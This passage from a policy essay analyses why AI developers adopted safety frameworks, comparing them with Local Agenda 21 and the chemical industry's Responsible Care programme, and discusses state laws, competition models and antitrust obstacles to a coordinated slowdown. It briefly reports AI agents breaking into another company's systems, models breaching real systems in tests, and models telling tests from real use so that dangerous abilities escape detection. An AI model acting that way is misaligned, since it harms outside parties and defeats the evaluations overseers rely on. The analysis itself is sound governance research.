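It is harder to decide whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. The company stopped part of the work, but continuing the rest complied with the framework only if the new security rules were strong enough safeguards for a Critical model, which OpenAI judged for itself. Still, it delayed valuable work and announced the delay, which is better evidence of implementation than a high score for a policy document.

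However, the framework may not have been the main cause. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, a Seoul signatory, caused a serious security incident at another company. OpenAI cited both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so the pause does not show what the framework would have achieved alone.

OpenAI scored highest in the White House study and second highest for its framework, but neither score could have shown an important gap in its precautions. The company acknowledged in August that it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. A framework can require good safeguards and still leave people exposed if the company applies them too narrowly.

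Axios reports that Anthropic, the other high scorer, then found that its models had also breached real systems during tests. These incidents don't show that companies with better frameworks are more dangerous, because Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the most capable models and may look harder for such problems or be more willing to disclose them.

Even a company that follows its framework exactly can miss a danger, because a threshold offers little protection if tests fail to detect that a model has crossed it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

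A framework also needs people to carry it out, and outsiders may struggle to find out who they are. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still had the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded it in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

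## Do the same drivers explain uptake among AI developers?

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had published a safety framework by December 2025. If the factors that led municipalities to adopt Local Agenda 21 also influence AI companies, they should help explain which companies published and when. No published study appears to have compared Local Agenda 21 with AI safety commitments, so the tests below are original reasoning that specialists have not yet critiqued.

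### Large companies and start-ups

Almost every large German city started a Local Agenda 21 and most villages did not, so large companies should have been likelier than small ones to publish a framework. At first sight they were. Nine signatories are large companies with other lines of business: Amazon, G42, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and Samsung. Seven of them published, or 78%. Of the ten start-ups, five did. (The remaining signatory, the Technology Innovation Institute, is a government research centre in Abu Dhabi and had no framework.)

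Most of that gap comes from China. Three of the five start-ups without a framework are Chinese, and five of the seven start-ups outside China (71%) published one. Size predicts publication poorly, since the two large companies that fell short, IBM and Samsung, had far more money and staff than Magic, a small coding start-up that published.

The likely reason is that a framework is cheap to write. A Local Agenda 21 needed a full-time expert, whereas a few employees can draft a framework and leave the expensive work for later. Magic's policy, as METR quotes it, named four dangers and promised to develop detailed tests for them before the company deployed frontier coding models. Postponing that work keeps the cost C low at adoption in the inequality for a council's decision.

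Capacity may matter more once testing begins. Seven of the twelve frameworks included a plan to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests. Magic and Cohere, two of the smaller companies, had no such plan. Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, didn't have one either, so money alone does not explain which companies make this commitment.

### Founders and executives

Case studies of Local Agenda 21 often credit a committed mayor for its uptake. The closest equivalent among AI developers would be company leaders who published a safety framework before anyone asked for one.

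Three companies published before the Seoul Commitments: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement. Only Anthropic is a clear example of publishing without government prompting. OpenAI published after the British government had asked leading developers to describe their safety policies ahead of its November 2023 AI summit. Google DeepMind probably knew the commitments were coming. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws and commitments by a Washington research centre, suggests that the Seoul text reflected weeks of negotiation with the companies.

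Even so, the prediction holds for these three pioneers. Their founders had all warned that advanced AI could be dangerous, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over how to handle that danger.

This explanation fails for the companies that followed. Elon Musk had been warning about AI for a decade, but xAI had only a draft framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 and didn't finish it until August. Meta published a complete framework a week before the summit, even though its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed such warnings. A leader's convictions seem to affect which companies go first, but to matter much less once there is a deadline.

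The evidence on the pioneers has the same weakness as the evidence on mayors. Founders who cared just as much, but whose companies failed or never got near the frontier, left no framework to study.

### Imitation

If companies adopt safety frameworks because other companies have, adoption should speed up as the number of frameworks grows, and later frameworks should resemble earlier ones.

METR sorts the contents of frameworks into nine elements, and the table counts how many of them each framework had in December 2025.

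| First published | Companies, with the number of elements out of nine |
|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | Anthropic 9, OpenAI 9, Google DeepMind 9 |
| June to December 2024 | Magic 7, Naver 5 |
| January to March 2025 | G42 9, Meta 9, Microsoft 9, Amazon 8, xAI 6, Nvidia 5, Cohere 4 |
| April to December 2025 | None |

The perfect scores in the first row are weak evidence, because METR first drew up its list by studying three early frameworks. In the later rows, which are more informative, G42, Meta and Microsoft included every item on the list, and Amazon left out only the condition for halting development.

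Some of the wording in the companies' frameworks is similar too. OpenAI's first framework graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft, its largest investor, used the same four grades in February 2025, two months before OpenAI dropped the lower two. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels" and Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds". Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all define a dangerous level of help with biological weapons partly by what a model would do for someone with a basic technical education.

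Companies may have copied one another or drawn on the same advice. METR offers example drafts and points to a list of components from the Frontier Model Forum. A shared template would produce similar documents even if no company had read a rival's.

The timing counts against imitation as the main cause of adoption. Three of the best-known developers had published by May 2024, but only two more companies did so in the rest of that year. By March 2025 the remaining signatories had twelve examples to copy, yet none of them published in the next nine months. Local Agenda 21 also stopped spreading in Germany when there were more examples than ever.

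Companies that imitated one another also left out many of the best provisions, which is why Stelling and colleagues found such a wide gap between the typical framework and a combination of the best parts of all twelve. The companies borrowed the outline of a framework more readily than the promises that would have required them to give something up. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because the texts were public and free to copy.

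### Organisations that spread know-how

In Germany, uptake rose after transfer institutions began to advise councils. An industry association, independent evaluators and government institutes have advised AI developers.

The industry association grew out of an earlier promise. In the July 2023 commitments, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to "establish or join a forum" for developing shared safety standards. Within a week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

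All six of these members published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen Seoul signatories. This doesn't show that membership led them to publish, since companies join such a forum because they are already interested in the subject. Membership did not make them quick to publish, either. Microsoft published a year and a half after helping to found the Forum, in the same few weeks as non-member companies.

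There is a stronger case that METR caused adoption, at least at the start. It introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR has since worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and it gives technical help to one of their regulators, the European Union's AI Office. Its role is much like that of Bavaria's advice centre, which worked with both councils and the state.

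METR also offers help to any frontier developer that wants a framework, and one of its example drafts is meant for companies not yet at the frontier. Six Seoul signatories still had not published a framework in December 2025. German villages lacked the staff to use the advice on offer, but these six companies could have adapted a free draft. This suggests that they lacked a reason to publish more than they lacked the know-how.

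Both signatories from the United Arab Emirates are in Abu Dhabi, which allows a small comparison. G42 had help from SaferAI and published a framework with all nine elements, while the Technology Innovation Institute did not publish a framework. But G42 also had to satisfy an American partner, Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024 under an agreement that included assurances to the American and Emirati governments about the responsible use of AI. Either SaferAI's help or Microsoft's investment could explain the difference.

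Government institutes came too late to explain which developers published safety frameworks. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under agreements with individual developers. It first reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. All five already had a framework when they signed. CAISI may help companies carry out their promises, which is where municipalities most often failed.

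### An invitation with a deadline

Echebarria and colleagues thought support from higher levels of government was the decisive cause of Local Agenda 21's wide uptake. The governments behind the Seoul Commitments offered companies no money, but they published a list of the companies that signed and set a deadline.

The Paris summit deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish their safety frameworks. Two companies published in the seven months after Seoul, and seven more did so in the first three months of 2025. Meta published a week before the summit opened on 10 February, and Amazon's framework and xAI's draft came out on the opening day. The deadline is the best explanation for this cluster, because neither the companies' size nor their leaders' beliefs changed that month.

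Most of these companies were American, but the British and South Korean governments had invited them. In Local Agenda 21, by contrast, the Basque government and the German states worked with councils on their own territory. A new American administration had taken office three weeks before the summit and did not want to talk about AI safety, but American companies still published.

The effect ended when the deadline passed. The Paris summit had a broader agenda than its predecessors and set no second date for companies that had missed the first. None of those companies published in the rest of 2025. In Britain, by contrast, officials wrote to councils that were falling behind on their Local Agenda 21 strategies.

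### The threat of law

Companies may also make promises to influence legislation or prepare for it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), in the version eight more companies signed that September, states that companies intend the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The signatories therefore expected rules of some kind.

California came close to passing strict rules for AI developers in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required them to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Seven companies published safety policies within six months of the veto, which suggests that fear of the bill was not the main reason to publish. If it had been, the veto should have slowed adoption.

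European law is harder to rule out as a driver. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and experts were drafting its code of practice in the months before the Paris summit. Companies that expected to need a framework for Europe had a reason to write one. But Mistral AI, a French company as exposed to European law as any other developer, did not publish a framework.

A more recent case fits the threat explanation better. In April 2026 Anthropic made a limited release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws on its own. CSIS reports that the White House then considered having the government review the most capable models before release. The White House's June order set up only a voluntary scheme. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made their testing agreements with CAISI during the same period. They may have hoped to avoid a compulsory review, although Mythos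 had also given everyone a new reason to want models tested.

### Laws that require a framework

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the resulting bill, SB 53, as narrower than its predecessor and focused on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

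| Law | Start of the duty | What it requires of the developers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Test the model, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents; no duty to publish a framework |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register with the state; publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
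| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits | Publish a framework and follow it; pay for an independent audit every year |

According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), companies must publish a framework if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from models the company uses only internally.

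SB 53 also addresses the unexplained revisions that Stelling and colleagues found. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. It must not make false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The law closely follows California's SB 53, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. On 17 November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

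The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law's framework and audit duties start a year later. Unlike New York's and California's laws, it requires audits. New York's bill originally included a similar requirement for outside checks, and California's gained one in July 2025, but legislators removed both before the bills became law.

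The European law instead requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to manage that risk, and the code of practice offers a framework as the way to show that they have. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

If a company publishes a framework because a state law would fine it for refusing, its decision doesn't show whether it would have published one voluntarily. A count of frameworks in 2027 will therefore measure something different from the December 2025 count, just as Danish strategies after 2003 could not show which councils cared about Local Agenda 21. The laws could also bring in companies that never signed a voluntary commitment. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws reach effectively every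 major frontier developer in the world, because they apply wherever users in those states can access a model.

Some choices remain voluntary. Developers below the revenue cutoff, probably including Magic, are free to withdraw their frameworks. Those above it still decide how strict their thresholds are, and SB 53 does not require anyone to hold back a dangerous model. The Danish law also let councils decide how demanding their strategies would be, and many wrote short, vague ones. In its summer 2026 assessment, the Future of Life Institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

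Legislators also borrowed from the companies. SB 53 states that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some of their reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. CSIS found that modest bills that mirrored existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. The states then copied each other. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as substantially modelled on the other two.

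Voluntary adoption therefore helped bring about the laws that replaced it. The twelve frameworks gave legislators a workable text and made it hard for the industry to call the idea impractical.

The three state laws may not last in their present form. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) traces the federal attempts to override them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, and an executive order that December threatened to withhold federal money instead. Several states narrowed their AI laws, but California, New York and Illinois did not give way. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would replace the three laws with a single national version.

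### Is "AI safety" a contested label?

Hostility to Agenda 21 gave American towns a reason to avoid the name. If "AI safety" had become equally unwelcome, companies might have dropped just the phrase, or the work as well.

Governments have moved away from emphasizing AI safety. The 2023 summit was called the AI Safety Summit, but the Paris summit was called the AI Action Summit and India's 2026 summit was called the AI Impact Summit. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

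Companies were publishing frameworks that month, so the change of mood did not stop them. It had no clear effect on their choice of words either. Two of the five frameworks from before 2025 have "safety" in the title, as do two of the seven from 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had already chosen "responsible scaling" and "preparedness" in 2023, when the word "safety" carried little political risk.

The word "safety" has not stopped legislation from passing either. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed by 110 votes to 0 in one chamber and 52 to 5 in the other, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework in Search of a Governance* (2026). Alabama's legislature had been just as united against Agenda 21. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point. Londono (2026), writing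 for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the companies' agreement with the White House as a positive step in many ways.

The Trump administration has fought state regulation of AI while asking companies to make their own safety promises. It opposes binding rules, whereas campaigners against Agenda 21 objected to the voluntary document itself. The prediction that a hostile political climate would reduce adoption of voluntary commitments has so far failed.

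Changes in vocabulary could confuse later counts. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order in September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies are supposed to write "super intelligence", but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some still write "AI". A researcher who searches government records for "AI safety" could miss work under other names, as surveys of Local Agenda 21 did in American towns.

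### How far the evidence goes

Twenty companies are too few to separate the effects of half a dozen causes. Kern and colleagues could compare hundreds of councils within one German state, but in a sample of twenty, a single company can change a result by several percentage points.

The causes also overlap with one another and with a company's home country. The first six members of the Frontier Model Forum are all American if Google DeepMind counts with Google, and so are the five developers that METR names as partners. These companies include the richest signatories and were the most exposed to Californian politics. The three Chinese signatories had none of these connections, and none of them published a framework. This could be because they were distant from the advisers, faced different pressure from their own government, or believed their models were not yet dangerous enough to need one.

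All twenty companies had also already agreed to publish when the test began. Comparing them can show how companies that kept the promise differ from those that did not, but it cannot show why Alibaba or DeepSeek never made that promise. The Spanish surveys that covered only committed councils had the same flaw.

Nobody has run an experiment on uptake, such as offering drafting help to a random half of the companies without a framework. California's $500 million revenue threshold may provide a rough substitute. If companies just above it publish frameworks and similar companies just below it do not, the law is probably the reason. But there may be only a handful of developers near the threshold in any year.

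## What changes when the adopters are competitors?

The comparison with Local Agenda 21 is weakest on competition, because AI companies have to take account of their rivals in a way that councils usually did not. A town that cleans up its river benefits even if the next town does nothing. An AI developer that holds back a dangerous model may protect people all over the world, but it alone bears the losses from the delay, and its customers can move to a rival that did not wait.

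Part of the difficulty is that most of the benefit of a safeguard goes to people other than the developer. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $100 million and prevents an expected $1 billion of harm, of which only $50 million would have fallen on the developer. The safeguard is well worth having, yet the developer loses $50 million by adding it. Councils had a similar problem, because nearly all the benefit of a town's cuts in carbon emissions went to people elsewhere. But a cautious developer may also lose sales, staff and investment to a careless one, whereas a town did not lose much to a neighbour that kept polluting.

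### The inequality with rivals

A council starts a Local Agenda 21 when B + S + N exceeds C + R. For a company, the right-hand side also needs a competitive loss. Let L be what the company would lose by adopting if none of its rivals did, and let q be the share of rivals that have adopted. If the loss shrinks steadily as rivals adopt, the company adopts when

B + S + N > C + R + L(1 − q)

In an invented example, the benefits on the left add up to 2, the ordinary costs C + R add up to 1, and L is 3. A company gains from adopting when 2 > 1 + 3(1 − q), which simplifies to q > 2/3. In an industry of seven companies, one that adopts breaks even if four of its six rivals have adopted, and gains only if at least five have.

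This produces two stable outcomes. If nobody has adopted, a company that goes first ends up 2 worse off, so nobody goes first. If all seven have adopted, each is 1 better off and has no reason to stop. If only some have adopted, the number tends to move towards none or all. Three adopters would give up because each would have only two careful rivals. If there were five, the other two companies would soon join because they would gain by doing so.

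The first council in a country to adopt Local Agenda 21 lacked only the example and advice that later councils had, but in this model the first careful company loses ground to its rivals. Adoption may therefore never start, even though every company would prefer that all of them adopt.

Full adoption is also less stable than the example suggests, because the inequality omits what a company could gain by dropping out. If one of the seven drops out, each of the other six loses 0.5. If all of that went to the dropout, it would gain 3 and give up 1, for a net gain of 2. The only stable outcome would then be for nobody to adopt, unless dropouts faced a penalty of more than 2.

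### One permanent holdout

Some companies may never adopt, whatever the others do. The table uses the same invented numbers to show how one such holdout affects the rest.

| Rivals each company has | Share that adopt if one never does | Gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −0.5 |
| 3 | 67% | 0 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 83% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.85 |

With three rivals or fewer, a single holdout is enough to stop everyone else, and with six it takes two. The calculation gives all rivals equal weight, but a holdout that leads the industry would do more damage than one whose models are years behind.

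Twelve Seoul signatories published safety frameworks although none of the large Chinese developers had done so, which suggests that publishing puts a company at little disadvantage against its rivals. The disadvantage comes later, when a framework requires the company to delay a model. That would explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and others wrote exceptions for rivals' behaviour into their policies. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

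A conditional promise can help a group reach full adoption if it is worded the right way. Suppose each of the seven companies promises to hold back dangerous models once at least five others have made the same promise. Then no company has to risk going first, because the promises take effect together. A clause that merely lets a company lower its safeguards when a rival is careless protects that company but gives the rival no reason to change.

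### Reputation as a reward

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) explains why companies join environmental programmes that cost them money by comparing these programmes to clubs. A golf club can keep non-members off its course, and many members can play on it without using it up. A voluntary programme offers its members a reputation in a similar way, since only they can advertise that they belong and any number can do so at once. In return, members mainly have to do the work that the programme requires.

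A company could try to earn the same reputation alone, but outsiders may not believe a promise that it can change whenever it likes. An AI developer can revise its own framework without asking anyone. Club rules can be harder to change. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, changes a standard only if two thirds of the members who took part in drafting and three quarters of all voting members agree.

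Members can also benefit from the reputation without doing the work. If many do, the name loses its value for everyone. Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions as remedies. The Seoul Commitments relied on disclosure alone, and the six companies that had published nothing by December 2025 were still signatories.

Strict rules make membership in a voluntary club more impressive but discourage companies from joining. A large membership makes the club's name better known, but if every company belongs, membership no longer identifies the most careful ones. *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) uses a mathematical model to study who should run such a club. In the model, a government that cannot control the club's size may prefer to let industry run it if the public benefits are low enough. The public benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe would be very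 high, so this result gives little support for letting AI companies run their own club.

The best evidence that a club can work comes from ISO 14001, a standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment. A facility that joins must review its practices, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems. Setting this up and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities complied with government rules better than they would have outside the programme, after allowing for their past records and for the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to join.

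Potoski and Prakash had no direct evidence of why the programme worked, though they suspected that its audits and good reputation both helped. Their result also concerns compliance with existing laws, so it does not show that such a programme can make companies careful where no law sets a standard.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer match for AI safety frameworks, because companies set their own targets and for years nobody outside checked them. The American industry's main trade association created it in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The public blamed the whole industry, and favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

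The association required all of its roughly 180 member companies to adopt Responsible Care. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member described the association's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time researchers first evaluated the programme.

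Those researchers were King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each facility, they then calculated

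relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for its size and type of production

A facility with a positive score polluted more than similar ones. Large, well-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, which fits the idea that they had more reputation to protect. But companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to belong.

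Members then cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox instead looked at changes within each company or facility, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test was weak because it depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Together, the results give no sign that membership sped up improvement, but they do not firmly establish that it slowed improvement.

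Responsible Care may have done more good than a comparison of members with non-members shows. The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and they fell faster after the programme began. Members improved no faster than before, so the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it.

A simple comparison can also mislead because companies chose whether to join. If those that found pollution hardest to cut were the keenest to join, the programme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant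 being studied. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme even though nothing had changed there.

By one estimate, membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel more than three years of that decline.

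The size of the effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version with a smaller sample, found that members did not cut pollution relative to output, and only some of its calculations showed an increase, of 7–9%. The method also assumes that a company does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. None of the three studies found the reduction that the programme promised.

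Membership could plausibly make a company less careful. King and Lenox argue that it made companies look alike to outsiders and gave each some protection after an accident, because a member could cite the programme as evidence that it had not been negligent. A company with that protection has less to fear from regulators and campaigners, so it has less reason to spend money on cleaner production.

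Industrial accidents may be a better comparison for AI than routine pollution, because the main fear with AI is a rare disaster. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examines accidents at 2,963 chemical plants over the same years, and later researchers cite it among studies in which self-regulation improved members' performance. The results for accidents and routine pollution may differ because an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on others. If that is right, AI developers will probably be more careful about failures that would hurt them directly than about those that would mainly hurt other people.

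### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the chemical industry responded to the research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification (quoted in Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). It also noted that a United Nations summit in Johannesburg had just recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. That recognition came two years after King and Lenox had published their results, so a programme can apparently gain a good reputation without evidence that it works.

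In 2006, the trade magazine Quality Digest explained why the association had decided to reform Responsible Care. By 2002, only 25% of the programme's requirements went beyond the law, down from 87% in 1988. Few outsiders recognised or supported the programme, and some wanted independent oversight. Members argued fiercely over certification before accepting it. AI frameworks could likewise come to add less to what the law requires, now that California, New York and Illinois are writing much of their content into legislation.

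Certification by an outside body became compulsory for members in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used emissions from 1996 to 2010 to compare 821 plants inside and outside the programme before and after the change. On average, certification had no discernible effect.

This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes the Joint Commitment's auditors will be enough. Andrew King has since argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes often combine outside checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. An auditor who confirms that a company has a management system may have no say over how much the company pollutes. The Joint Commitment's auditors have a better task, since they are supposed to assess whether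 safety controls work, but they report to the company's board.

### Customers, investors and courts

People outside an industry can reward companies for caution. Ford required its suppliers to have ISO 14001 certification, for instance, so a supplier without it risked losing a large customer. Potoski and Prakash cite an American programme in which government inspections of participating companies fell by 6.6% while those of other companies rose by 8%.

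Consumers do not reliably reward companies for joining voluntary programmes. In one study, women were more likely to buy clothes when told that the makers had joined a programme to reduce water pollution, but the information had no effect on men or on people shopping in outlet stores. There is little comparable evidence on whether AI customers or insurers favour careful developers, and customers who want the most capable model may favour less careful ones.

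Courts may become a stronger influence. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. Anthropic warned potential investors in its share-offering prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Investors who expect such claims have a reason to ask about safety, but neither the lawsuit nor the prospectus shows that they have paid more for a careful company.

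Suppose a company without adequate safeguards in the invented example expects to lose 1 through lawsuits. Adopting then becomes worthwhile once three of its six rivals have adopted, instead of five. If the expected loss is more than 2, adopting is worthwhile even if all its rivals refuse, and the loss exceeds the most a company could gain by dropping out. Full adoption is then the only stable outcome.

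This works only if courts and investors can tell careful companies from careless ones. If they treat a signature or a published framework as proof of care, they may give companies the same kind of insurance that King and Lenox suspected Responsible Care provided.

### Can a few companies agree more easily?

There are only a few main AI developers, whereas Germany had more than 13,000 municipalities. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups act together more easily, because one or two members may care enough about the result to contribute more than their share. King and Lenox think this explains why a company as large as DuPont would join Responsible Care even if others did little. Researchers testing Olson's theory have found conflicting results.

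The American nuclear power industry is the most encouraging case. Its companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and King and Lenox cite research that credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. But few companies took part, regulation had limited competition between them, and the institute could report a company to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

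AI developers are also few in number, but they compete fiercely, and no regulator backs their agreements in the same way. A small group can reach an agreement more easily, but a single holdout can also break it more easily.

Events in September 2026 showed how quickly a small group can respond to a proposal. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to cooperate on slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk all agreed the same day. Six days later, subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued the companies.

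### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Huamani reports that the subscribers accuse the four companies of agreeing to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. The subscribers do not object if a company slows down on its own, or if it asks the government for regulation or an exemption.

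The lawsuit therefore targets the step that would remove the competitive loss. A company that slows down alone bears the full L, while companies that agree to slow down together risk a claim for damages. Councils faced no such legal risk, and the Basque government could bring them together to coordinate their plans openly. Antitrust law can also make agreements harder to enforce, since it often limits the penalties an industry association can impose on its members. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of the law may deter even joint safety testing and information sharing.

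Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

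The request for an antitrust exemption met with distrust. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse".

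These critics have a point, because an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies from newer rivals and keep prices high. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether companies had paused for safety or for profit. Companies also already have some legal room to cooperate, and Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

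The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust experts on whether companies need special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One warned that a Supreme Court precedent may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

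Such guidance could make it safer for companies to share test results or agree on common standards. An agreement to delay models is legally riskier, but companies need it most if each would lose too much by waiting alone. One of the Chamber's experts wanted the government to regulate AI development in advance instead. A law would bind even unwilling companies in the country that passed it, whereas an antitrust exemption would only help companies that already wanted to cooperate.
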